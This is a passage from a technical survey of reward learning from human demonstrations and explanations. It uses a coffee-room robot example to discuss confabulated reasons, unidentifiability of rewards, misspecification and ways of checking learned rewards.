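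Ghosal and colleagues evaluate their learners by planning with the average reward. The assistant built by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues picks the action with the lowest expected cost over all possible goals. Both groups could compute exact posteriors because their problems were small. Ghosal and colleagues used 1,000 candidate rewards, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues listed every possible goal.

A designer can also turn statements into hard constraints. As β grows without limit, the detours require a + b to be at least 2, and the counterfactual statement requires b to be at most 2. Laptop and Both satisfy these conditions, while Rug and Neither don't. Hard constraints are easy to compute with, but using them assumes that the teacher is never wrong. If a teacher contradicts themselves, there may be no reward that satisfies every constraint, whereas an estimate based on a likelihood would only become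 less certain.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses such constraints to compare types of feedback. It argues that comparisons can narrow down the reward further than demonstrations or corrections because they can rank any two trajectories, even ones with different starting points. This advantage depends on having informative pairs to rank. The coffee room has only two routes from one starting point, so a comparison there imposes the same constraint as a detour.

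A penalty, such as the masking loss of Hwang and colleagues, falls between a constraint and a likelihood. Unlike a likelihood, it doesn't give the probability of each sentence under each reward, so the designer can't test whether it predicts what teachers say and has to judge it by the behaviour it leads to.

### Combined and single-source learning compared

In recent experiments, Brown and colleagues compared LEOPARD with the usual method of fitting a reward to demonstrations first and then adjusting it with preferences. With limited feedback of both kinds, LEOPARD did better by a significant margin, and learning from several types of feedback was often better than learning from one. However, the feedback was synthetic, and a program generated each preference from the same Boltzmann rule that LEOPARD assumes, so the teacher model was guaranteed to be correct.

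Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and preferences between descriptions. They trained a separate reward model on each type and averaged the six predictions. The average matched the best single type on one simulated running robot, but on a walking robot it did no better than the typical single type, and sometimes worse. In preliminary tests, combining only some of the types worked better than combining all six.

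When one type of feedback gives no information about a feature, a joint likelihood determines that feature's weight from the other types, whereas an average of six models still includes the uninformed model's estimate. Metz and colleagues tried giving uncertain models less influence on the average, and suspect that the models' uncertainty estimates were poor.

Descriptions were generally among the best single types in these experiments and held up well when the researchers added noise. But each description paired a group of similar situations with their average true reward. This is closer to "passing the laptop loses 4 points" than to "because of the laptop", and few people could supply 10,000 such descriptions.

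Masked IRL's gains also don't show how much language adds to demonstrations alone, because every method that Hwang and colleagues compared received both. The gains show only that a learner can make better use of the language it is given.

Work on inferring goals offers cleaner comparisons. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) reports that adding instructions to observed actions helped a model infer the true goal much faster, and that the actions resolved ambiguities in the instructions. The model's guesses also correlated closely with those of people who saw the same evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that their combined system identified goals more accurately, and helped more efficiently, than systems that used only actions or took instructions literally.

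The words in both studies were requests about what to do next, and the learner chose among a few goals. The 2020 pilot by Tulli and colleagues did test explanations with and without demonstrations, but its learner received the rewards directly.

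## Testing the assumptions against real teachers

Soft feature naming favours Laptop over Rug by 54.6 to 1 after a single sentence from the teacher. That confidence is justified only if teachers explain the way the formula describes. Together, the explanation likelihoods rely on five assumptions about the teacher.

| Assumption | How it could fail in the coffee room |
|---|---|
| The teacher knows the reason | The teacher takes the detour out of habit and names the laptop because it sounds plausible |
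| The teacher reports the reason truthfully | The teacher minds the rug but blames the laptop to avoid seeming fussy |
| The teacher names what made the difference | The teacher minds both objects and mentions only the laptop |
| The teacher means the learner's features | The teacher says "laptop" and means the charging cable |
| The explanation concerns the same reward as the behaviour | The teacher goes round because the rug is slippery, then describes what a careful person should protect |

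### Do people know their own reasons?

The classic evidence against the first assumption comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons, and virtually everybody denied that it had mattered when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer a plausible cause of their behaviour from general beliefs about what causes such behaviour, much as an onlooker would.

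Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) went further by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. Some justified the choice with details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness. Members of the group later found it in supermarket shoppers choosing jam and tea, who noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and in people answering a survey on moral questions.

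Neither result shows how often ordinary explanations are wrong. The stockings were identical, so no difference between them could explain a shopper's choice, and few people would think of position as a cause. The swapped photographs show only that people can give fluent reasons for choices they did not make. A teacher who walks round a laptop can see an obvious candidate for the cause. It may be the right one, but the teacher's confidence is little evidence that it is.

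### What made-up reasons do to the odds

Psychologists call a sincere but made-up reason a confabulation. Suppose the teacher confabulates 40 per cent of their reasons by picking "laptop" or "rug" at random, and chooses the rest by soft naming with β = 1. Under Laptop, the probability of hearing "laptop" is 0.6 × 0.982 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.789. Under Rug, it is 0.6 × 0.018 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.211. The odds of Laptop over Rug fall from 54.6 to 3.7.

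| Share of reasons picked at random | Odds of Laptop over Rug after "laptop" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 54.6 to 1 |
| 10% | 14.1 to 1 |
| 20% | 7.7 to 1 |
| 40% | 3.7 to 1 |
| 60% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 100% | 1 to 1 |

Most of the drop in the odds comes from the first few made-up reasons, because the original odds depended on Rug teachers almost never saying "laptop". A higher β can't restore the original odds, because they would still be only 4 to 1 if the teacher reported the other 60 per cent of reasons perfectly.

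With the three detours and equal priors, the posterior is now 0.526 for Laptop, 0.333 for Both and 0.140 for Rug. A learner that doesn't allow for confabulation will still give Rug 0.012, and if the teacher really minds the rug, it will be confidently wrong roughly one time in five.

Random picking is also a generous assumption. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people who don't know their reason give a plausible one, and most people would find a laptop more plausible than a rug. If all the made-up reasons are "laptop", the odds of Laptop over Rug after hearing "laptop" fall to 2.4 to 1. The odds of Rug over Laptop after hearing "rug" are still the full 54.6 to 1, because no teacher in this model would make up that reason. A learner should therefore give more weight to a reason that an onlooker would not have guessed.

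### Access to causes and access to values

One reply is that a robot needs to know what the teacher wants, not what caused the detour. People could be poor judges of causes and still know what they value. For example, someone who can't say why they took a detour may still know that they don't want coffee near their laptop. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans.

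If this is right, a learner can trust the relevance reading of "because of the laptop" more than the counterfactual reading, which depends on the kind of causal claim that people may get wrong. But the relevance reading provides weaker evidence, since it doesn't distinguish Laptop from Both.

Johansson and colleagues reported in 2014 that people who chose one of two faces, and then accepted the other when it was swapped in, were more likely to choose that other face when they saw the pair again. Giving a reason for a choice may therefore help create the preference it describes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites survey research in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

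The reply also doesn't justify the fifth assumption. If the teacher takes the detour out of habit but sincerely values the laptop, only the sentence is good evidence about the reward. The joint likelihood uses one θ for both the sentence and the detours, so maximizing it fits the reward to the habit as well.

### Which reasons people choose to give

A teacher who knows every reason still has to choose which ones to mention. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2019) reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He found that explanations are usually contrastive, that people pick one or two causes from a much longer list, favoring unusual ones, and that they fit the explanation to what they think the listener already believes.

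Soft naming assumes that teachers tend to name the feature with the largest penalty. If they name the most unusual feature instead, they will mention a laptop left out this morning but not a rug that has lain there for years, however large the penalty for crossing the rug. A teacher with the reward Both would then almost always say "laptop", and the odds of Laptop over Both would fall from 2 to 1 to about even. The same happens if the teacher assumes that the robot already knows about rugs.

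*Show or Tell?* (2020) reports a similar pattern in teaching experiments. Many teachers who used a chat window told the learner at once which objects were most valuable, such as pink circles, and mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless. Methods that treat an unmentioned feature as irrelevant would have valued the triangles correctly, but only because triangles were in fact worthless.

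The learner also has to know which alternative the teacher is comparing with. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) studies the reverse case, in which a robot teaches a person by demonstration. Standard IRL compares each demonstration with paths that change one action and then continue optimally. In the paper's example, a delivery robot drives through two patches of mud because the detour would be too long. One of the standard alternatives avoids mud at first and then drives through it, which no reward in that task would produce. A person who had already seen the robot avoid a single patch would more likely expect it to go round both. Lee and colleagues chose demonstrations by predicting what the person would expect. In their user study, this improved people's predictions of the robot's behaviour on difficult tests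 but worsened them on easy ones.

The evidence on honesty is more encouraging. The mushroom guides in the 2022 experiment by Sumers and colleagues almost always told the truth. But the experimenters had assigned the mushrooms' values, so the guides had nothing to hide. Teachers who are explaining their own preferences may have a motive to mislead, as when a guest who dislikes the host's rug blames something else.

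### When language teaches better than demonstration

The fourth assumption, that teacher and learner share the same features, has had the most direct test. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired online participants as teacher and learner in a game about collecting objects. Each object was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which gives eight kinds. A hidden rule made each kind worth +1 or −1. The learner moved an avatar for eight seconds to collect objects. The teacher, who could see the values, then either sent chat messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner stated the value of each kind.

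The first experiment used rules at three levels of complexity, and the analysis included 208 pairs. The simplest rule depended on one feature, for example that every blue object was good, and the harder ones combined several. Learners taught by language knew significantly more of the values at the end, and their advantage grew as the rules became more complex. Learners taught by demonstration tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one. Their teachers may have contributed by deliberately teaching a "good enough" version of a hard rule.

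In the second experiment, with 284 pairs, half of the teachers could no longer see the objects' colour, shape or fill, only where the good and bad ones were. They had to write messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative", and the learners, who still saw everything, had to work out what those objects had in common. Without shared features, language became much less effective, and pairs who used it scored lower than pairs who used demonstrations, even with the simplest rule.

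Demonstrations worked about as well whether or not the teacher could see the features. Most demonstration teachers simply played well, and 75 per cent of their 1,430 demonstrations earned the highest possible score for the level. A teacher can do this without knowing how the learner perceives the objects. With harder rules, demonstration teachers rated the task as easy, but their learners rated it as difficult.

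For the coffee room, this suggests that the weight on explanations should depend on how well the teacher's vocabulary matches the robot's features. If the robot has a laptop feature and the teacher uses the word as the robot does, the robot can learn from one sentence what it could not learn from any number of detours. If the teacher says "laptop" but means the cable, the detours are safer evidence. A pragmatic learner has the same problem, because most rational speech act models assume that both sides know what the words refer to, as Sumers and colleagues note.

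The problem is probably worse in the game than it would be in a kitchen, since the learner couldn't ask what a message meant. But the game also made teaching easier, because the teachers could see the values on their screens and never had to work out what they wanted. The experiment therefore tests whether people can pass on a rule they've been given, but not whether they know what they want themselves.

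### Separating reward from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that ignoring explanations and collecting more behaviour can't avoid these problems without assumptions about how the person plans. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. The learner observes only the policy p(R). For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward, such as one that produces the same policy whatever the reward is.

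In the coffee room, the same detours fit all of the following pairs.

| Planner | Reward | Best route for a robot with this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best route | Laptop | Detour |
| Takes the worst route | Laptop with every sign reversed | Straight |
| Takes the detour whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Either |

Watching the teacher in enough different rooms resolves the ambiguity between Laptop and Rug, but not the ambiguity among the three pairs of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows the teacher's policy in every situation, and the three pairs still fit equally well. Without assumptions about the planner, whatever the robot does, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

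Preferring simple hypotheses, the usual response to such results, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward. Any pair that fits has to generate the person's policy, and the habit pair needs little else. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols, so a sensible reward and its opposite are about equally simple. A pair that matches human judgement has to include much more, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what a person will pay for wine or chocolate. They conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex, and support this with arguments of this kind. They prove the results about the degenerate pairs for any programming language that can express the sign reversal and similar operations briefly.

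They conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as a reasonable preference or a mistake, and that observation can't supply them. The Boltzmann rule is one such assumption. A related forum post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, points out that in physics, the choice between two theories that make identical predictions would make no practical difference. The choice does matter for a robot, because the robot acts on the reward and not on the prediction.

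Explanations seem to help distinguish between rewards that produce the same behavior, since they describe what happened inside the planner. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and think that her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his manner, that his are better. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she had calculated the odds or studied Bob, and Alice could also tell them which she had done.

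But speaking is also behaviour, so if the policy includes what the teacher says, the same theorem applies to words and movements together. A planner that always takes the detour and says "because of the laptop" fits every reward, including zero. The learner can rule out this planner only by assuming that people's stated reasons depend on their actual reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their result for observed behaviour and don't discuss explanations as a separate source. They do reject simply using a person's assessment of their own rationality, because it changes with the person's history and with how someone asks.

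Learning from explanations therefore replaces an assumption about how people act with one about how they talk. This can still be progress, because a designer can check one assumption where the other is doubtful. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known, then learning the mapping from behaviour to reward directly. A designer could similarly calibrate the explanation model on teachers with assigned penalties, but this assumes that people talk about assigned rewards the way they talk about their own. The research on self-report gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

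### Which errors the learner can tolerate

No model of a person is exactly right, so the practical question is which errors matter. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) answer this for a learner with unlimited data. Let f be the learner's model, which maps a reward to predicted data, and let g describe how the teacher actually produces data. If the true reward is R*, the learner learns a reward R′ such that f(R′) = g(R*). The error doesn't matter if R′ is always equivalent to R*. They consider two rewards equivalent either when they have the same optimal policies or when they rank all policies in the same order, depending on the standard used.

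Their central lemma is that f tolerates g exactly when g = f ∘ t for some change of reward t that preserves equivalence. In other words, the real teacher must behave as the model predicts for a harmlessly altered reward. The lemma requires that f would learn an equivalent reward if it were correct. For the ranking standard, the harmless changes are multiplying by a positive number, potential shaping, moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward, and any combination of these.

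A wrong β passes this test, because changing β has the same effect on behaviour as rescaling the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same equivalence and adds the condition that the rescaled reward must be within the limits the learner allows.

The coffee-room learner breaks that condition because it fixes the cost of a step at 1. Suppose the true reward is Laptop and the teacher's β is 0.25, but the learner assumes 1. After enough trips, it infers a total penalty of 2.5 instead of 4. If the detour now grows to 5 steps, the teacher would still prefer it, since its total reward is −5 and the straight route's is −6. The learner would go straight, because its inferred reward gives the straight route −4.5 and the detour −5.

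If habit makes the detour as attractive as one extra point of reward would, the learner adds that point to the penalties for the laptop and the rug. No rescaling will remove it, so habit fails the test. Skalse and Abate also show that the standard models aren't robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Their 2024 follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures the size of the error rather than only testing whether the rewards are equivalent, and concludes that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. *Supervised Reward Inference* likewise describes reward inference as highly brittle when the behavioural model is wrong.

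The method does not visibly fail when the behavioural model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model still leads to a well-defined reward, but that reward need not be the agent's own.

The theorems about particular models, including those from 2025 and 2026, cover only behaviour. The lemma also covers sentences, because f can turn a reward into any kind of data. For example, the teacher with the reward Laptop who picks 40 per cent of their reasons at random says "laptop" 79 per cent of the time over many independent explanations. A learner that doesn't allow for confabulation infers that a − b is 1.3, when it is really 4. If the learner already knows from the detours that a + b is 4, it concludes that the penalty is 2.7 for the laptop and 1.3 for the rug. The rug's true penalty is zero, so the error changes which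 routes the robot prefers, and the model doesn't tolerate it.

Adding explanations can even turn a harmless error into a harmful one. Suppose the learner estimates the cost of a step instead of fixing it, so a wrong β for the detours would only rescale the reward. The true reward is again Laptop. The teacher's β is 0.5 for walking and 1 for speaking, but the learner assumes 1 for both. From many trips, including some through an empty room, it infers that the cost of a step is 0.5 and that a + b is 2. From many sentences, it infers that a − b is 4. Together these give a = 3 and b = −1, so the learner wrongly infers that the teacher likes walking on rugs. It would not have inferred anything false about the rug from the trips alone.

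### Mistaking a literal teacher for a pedagogical one

Pragmatic learners add a further assumption, that the teacher chooses words or demonstrations in order to inform. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is safer to make this assumption or to leave it out. A literal human (H₀) just does the task, and a literal robot (R₀) assumes so. A pedagogic human (H₁) tries to teach the literal robot, and a pedagogic robot (R₁) assumes that the human is teaching. If U is the payoff that the human and the robot share, then

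U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The left inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human. The middle one holds because the pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. The right one holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. Together, they show that taking a teacher too literally is never worse than wrongly assuming that someone is teaching.

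In one example, a robot has the rule that walking on the pavement is always allowed and must learn whether walking on the grass is too. A teacher would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed, so a pedagogic robot that sees someone on the pavement infers that the grass is forbidden. That inference is too strong if the person was only going home. A literal robot, which doesn't assume that the person is teaching, errs by inferring too little.

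The theorem covers any game with a shared payoff, so it also applies to a teacher who speaks. But the test with people used only demonstrations, taken from the tile experiment of Ho and colleagues. As expected, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Contrary to the theorem's ranking, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, although that difference was not significant.

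Part of the reason may be that people differ in how much they teach. In the experiment by Ho and colleagues, the literal model fit better for 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0 per cent of those asked to teach. Ho and colleagues also found that, once participants had stepped on a coloured tile, those who were showing made 87 per cent of their visits to coloured tiles, compared with 82 per cent for those who were just doing the task, so a robot would have little evidence for telling the two groups apart. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70 per cent of the teachers followed the pedagogic model, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still the more accurate of the two in these simulations, so real teachers must depart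 from the model in other ways.

They also gave the pedagogic robot a mixed model of the human, which predicted people's behaviour much better but didn't improve the robot's inferences. They then proved that a model can predict people better and still be worse for inferring what they want. Their abstract example also applies to explanations. Suppose a designer has nine explanations from teachers whose rewards are known.

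| Explanation | Times given | Probability under model 1 | Probability under model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop teacher: "the laptop" | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Laptop teacher: "stuff in the way" | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Rug teacher: "stuff in the way" | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Rug teacher: "the rug" | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 assigns the nine explanations four times the probability that model 2 does, mainly because it correctly predicts how often Rug teachers say "the rug". This doesn't help the learner infer the reward, because only Rug teachers use that phrase and both models identify them from it with certainty. The models' inferences differ only when a teacher says "stuff in the way". Model 1 then gives even odds, while model 2 favours Rug by 2 to 1, which matches the data. With equal priors, the joint probability of the correct rewards behind the three vague explanations is 0.125 under model 1 and 0.148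 under model 2. A designer who chose the model that better predicts teachers' explanations would therefore choose model 1, even though it is worse at inferring their rewards.

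## Checking the learned reward and asking for what is missing

A model that predicts explanations well can still infer the wrong reward, so a designer needs several checks on the result. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out that people use reward learning when nobody can write down the true reward, so the designer can't compare the learned reward with the true one. The designer can instead compare the learned reward with other data, try other assumptions, or test it in other rooms. Each check can miss an error that another would catch.

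### Fit each source alone

The designer fits one reward to the demonstrations and another to the explanations, then compares the two. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) recommends comparing the behaviour each reward leads to rather than the reward values, since rescaling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. For the coffee robot, the designer can use each fitted reward to plan routes through a range of rooms and see where the routes differ.

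A difference in scale can still reveal a wrong β. In an earlier example, the teacher's β was half as large for walking as for speaking, and a learner that assumed one β for both wrongly concluded that the teacher liked walking on rugs. The error disappears if the designer lets the two fits have different scales and halves the estimate from the sentences. The learner then finds penalties of 2 for the laptop, 0 for the rug and 0.5 for a step, which are half the true penalties.

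Rescaling doesn't help if the two fits disagree about which object matters, for example because the teacher blames the rug but walks across rugs in other rooms. At least one of the two likelihoods must be wrong. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that the learner should then use a broader distribution over rewards instead of multiplying the likelihoods. In their tests on a toy problem, every method traded caution against usefulness, because a learner that considers many rewards possible has less information to guide its actions.

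Agreement between the fits is weaker evidence than disagreement. A false belief the teacher holds about the laptop, for example, will affect both fits in the same way. In the original coffee room, the fits can also differ little, since the detours give the total penalty and the words give how it is divided.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) suggests a similar check for a robot already in use. The designer fits a new reward to all the data collected so far and measures its distance from the old one. A small distance supports continuing, but it only shows that the estimate is stable. If the robot has never left the coffee room, new detours will leave the same rewards tied.

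### Predict data kept out of the fit

A good fit should also predict demonstrations and explanations that the learner hasn't seen. Held-out detours from the same room can rule out Neither, but they can't distinguish between Laptop, Rug and Both, because those three predict the detours equally well.

The learner can use held-out explanations to test its model of how the teacher talks. Suppose it has settled on the reward Laptop, and the teacher then gives 20 new explanations, blaming the laptop in 16 and the rug in 4. Under soft feature naming with β = 1, a teacher with that reward would blame the rug at least four times in only about one in 2,500 sets of 20, so either the reward or the model of how the teacher talks is wrong.

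This problem may stay hidden if the learner can adjust the penalties freely, because it can match a teacher's made-up reasons by shrinking the difference between the penalties. A stricter check is to fit the reward to demonstrations from several rooms and then use it to predict the explanations.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports experiments that fitted rewards to 52,326 comparisons between trajectories. The learned rewards predicted held-out comparisons about as well as the ones they were fitted to, but policies trained on these rewards did very badly under the true reward. Even rewards with over 99 per cent accuracy sometimes led to poor policies. In a task where a robot feeds a person, one learned reward correctly ranked spilling food below feeding, but also rewarded the robot for moving the spoon behind the person's head.

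One way to check a learned reward is to train a new policy on it and watch what the policy does. *IR³* (2026), which applies IRL to language models, uses this check because a recovered reward can match the original on average and still differ where it matters most for training. Its new policies recovered 96 to 99 per cent of the original model's improvement over its starting point. But *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* notes that when a new policy fails, the designer can't tell from its behaviour whether the reward or the training was wrong. That paper instead changes the inputs to the reward and looks at how the output responds, although some of the oddities this finds may be harmless.

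### Vary β and λ

Neither β nor λ comes from the teacher, so a conclusion that depends on the value of either needs more data. To check for this, the designer can refit the reward with several values of each and see whether the robot's choices change.

Suppose the robot must cross a room with a rug but no laptop. It can go straight across the rug in 2 steps or take a 3-step detour. The extra step lowers the reward by 1, so a robot that averages over the posterior should cross the rug if the rug's mean penalty is below 1. The table uses the three original detours, one explanation ("because of the laptop"), and soft naming with β = 1.

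| Weight on the explanation, λ | Expected penalty for the rug | Robot's route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | Detour |
| 0.25 | 1.43 | Detour |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | Detour |
| 1 | 0.71 | Straight |
| 2 | 0.41 | Straight |

The robot's route depends on λ even though Laptop remains the best estimate at every λ above zero. The route also changes if the designer keeps λ at 1 and lowers the β for explanations. When this β is 0.5, the expected penalty is 0.98 and the robot goes straight, but when it is 0.25, the expected penalty is 1.38 and the robot takes the detour.

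This check reveals conclusions that depend on the designer's settings, but not errors that occur under every setting. If the teacher said "laptop" but meant the charging cable, the learner will attribute the problem to the laptop at every λ above zero.

### Test where the remaining candidates disagree

The room with a rug and no laptop is also the right place to test the teacher, because Laptop, Rug and Both predict different behaviour there. The designer can make the test more informative by choosing the length of the detour.

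| Candidate reward | Return, straight route | Probability of going straight, 3-step detour | Probability of going straight, 4-step detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | −2 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Rug | −6 | 0.047 | 0.119 |
| Both | −4 | 0.269 | 0.5 |
| Neither | −2 | 0.731 | 0.881 |

The shorter detour is better for distinguishing Laptop from Both. Its extra cost of 1 is halfway between the rug's penalty under Laptop (0) and under Both (2), so the best route differs between the two rewards. If the teacher goes straight five times, the odds of Laptop over Both are 148 to 1 with the 3-step detour and 17 to 1 with the 4-step detour. The test can't distinguish Laptop from Neither, but the original detours already did.

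A teacher who always takes the long way out of habit would appear to dislike the rug, so a third room with no laptop and no rug serves as a control. Under every candidate, the teacher takes the direct route in this room with probability 0.731, so five detours in a row would happen about once in 700 sets of five trips. The designer can also use these trips to estimate β.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources of data together leave less ambiguity than either does alone, provided that neither already settles everything the other does. However, they observe that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguity within a single environment.

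The test can't distinguish between features that still occur together in the new room. Whoever removes the laptop usually takes the charging cable too, so the teacher will go straight whichever of the two they were avoiding. To separate them, the designer needs another room with the cable but no laptop. The test also can't reveal a false belief about the laptop, because the teacher will act on that belief in every room.

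### Let the learner explain its reward

Instead of building more rooms, the designer can have the learner explain what it has inferred and ask a human tester to judge the explanations. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) combines this check with IRL from ranked demonstrations, which don't have to be good.

One example is a self-driving car whose training data show drivers stopping for people with dogs. The data never include a dog alone, so a reward that ignores dogs fits the data as well as one that protects them. The method alternates between checking the reward and improving it.

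1. The learner finds the most probable reward given the rankings, using the comparison formula.
2. The tester picks a situation from the training data and asks the learner to explain its reward there.
3. The learner reports the reward and how much each feature contributes to it. In the example, a low weight on dogs reveals that the car might not stop for a dog alone.
4. The tester approves or rejects the explanation. After a rejection, the tester either states the correct contributions or chooses between explanations from two candidate rewards.
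5. The learner updates its beliefs and repeats the process until it passes every test.

In the coffee room, a learner that had settled on Rug would attribute a penalty of 4 to the rug and none to the laptop. The teacher would reject this explanation and choose the one generated by Laptop. Recognising a reason is easier than producing one, but the experiments on choice blindness suggest that people may also accept a plausible reason that isn't their own.

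Mahmud and colleagues tested three types of explanation. A gradient gives the change in reward for a small change in each feature. A saliency map gives the size of that change without its sign. LIME fits a simple linear model to the reward in nearby situations. For a linear reward, the gradient is the list of weights, so a tester who could state it exactly would reveal the whole reward at once. With d features, a saliency map would leave up to 2ᵈ possible combinations of signs.

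Choosing between two explanations is more realistic. Each choice halves the set of possible rewards on average, so seven choices remove about 99 per cent of it. This assumes that the explanations point in random directions, and Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that they may not in practice.

The experiments used five small simulated problems. In each, the training data hid a distinction that mattered in the test. The table gives the average test reward when the learner had only rankings and when it also had choices between explanations.

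| Problem and what the training data hid | Rankings only | With gradients | With saliency maps | With LIME | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld: water was always in the same places | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk: dogs always came with people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand: lava never appeared | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav: roads with good phone reception tended to have bad accident records | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −5.07 | −3.58 |
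| CoinRush: coins and enemies always had the same colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 | 29.34 |

Rewards learned with gradient or LIME explanations came close to the true reward on most problems. Adding saliency maps gave much worse results on DogWalk than rankings alone, because a learner that knows dogs matter may still reward the car for responding to them wrongly. More rankings could not replace explanations, since they came from the same limited situations. Accuracy on new situations stopped improving after 128 rankings for linear rewards and 1,024 for neural networks.

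The benefit depends partly on the set-up. *REVEALE* (2023), an earlier workshop paper by the same three researchers, tested versions of the same problems. On CoinRush, choices between LIME explanations scored slightly below rankings alone (32.0 against 33.3). Neither paper reports an experiment with human testers. Karalus also objects that the method learns offline from a fixed set of recordings and works only where people can understand the features.

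For linear rewards, the method gives zero probability to every reward that conflicts with the tester's feedback, so one wrong answer can permanently rule out the true reward. The workshop paper gives a softer version for neural networks, where rewards with more similar explanations are more probable and a weight λ sets how strong this preference is. In both versions, the tester can approve only explanations that use features the learner has.

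### Detecting what the teacher didn't attend to

A tester has to notice which feature is wrong. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), the method that Merker and colleagues developed for the person who carries a cup past a laptop, has the robot look for doubtful features itself and ask for new demonstrations. It starts by giving each feature its own β:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ)).

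Here βᵢ measures how much attention the teacher pays to feature i. The formula contains only the product βᵢθᵢ, so a teacher who doesn't care about the feature (θᵢ = 0) behaves the same as one who cares but isn't paying attention to it (βᵢ = 0).

The robot can detect that one of the two has happened. A feature's value tends to vary less across demonstrations when people attend to it, so the robot calculates the variance of each feature. Since some features naturally vary more than others, Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators attending to each possible subset of the features and recorded how much each feature varied when they attended to it and when they didn't.

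The robot then compares every subset of features that the teacher might have neglected. Suppose the observed variation in distance to the laptop is 3 times as probable if the teacher neglected that feature, and the variation in the cup's tilt is 10 times as probable if the teacher attended to it. With equal priors, the probability that the teacher neglected only the laptop is 30/44, or 68 per cent, and the probability that the teacher neglected neither feature is 23 per cent. The calculation treats the variances as independent, although features are often correlated.

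Irrelevant features also vary widely, and asking about all of them would waste the person's time. A language model (GPT-5.2) first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. This could remove a feature that matters to someone with an unusual preference, and the robot would then never ask about it.

Variance shows which features the teacher neglected, but it can't separate features that always occur together. In the original coffee room, the teacher avoids the laptop and the rug on every trip, so neither feature varies. ASQ would conclude that the teacher had attended to both, even if one of them made no difference.

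### The question and the weighted likelihood

Once the robot has identified a neglected feature, it tells the person it is uncertain how to handle it and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. If the person now keeps the cup well away from the laptop, the earlier variation probably came from neglect. If the distance still varies, the person may not mind how close the cup gets.

The learner fits one θ to both sets of demonstrations but gives each set its own β:

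L(θ) = Σ_first log P(τ | θ, β_first) + Σ_new log P(τ | θ, β_new).

For the first demonstrations, β is low for the neglected feature and high for the others. For the new ones, β is high for the feature the robot named and low for the rest. Each set therefore mainly informs the weights of the features the teacher was attending to.

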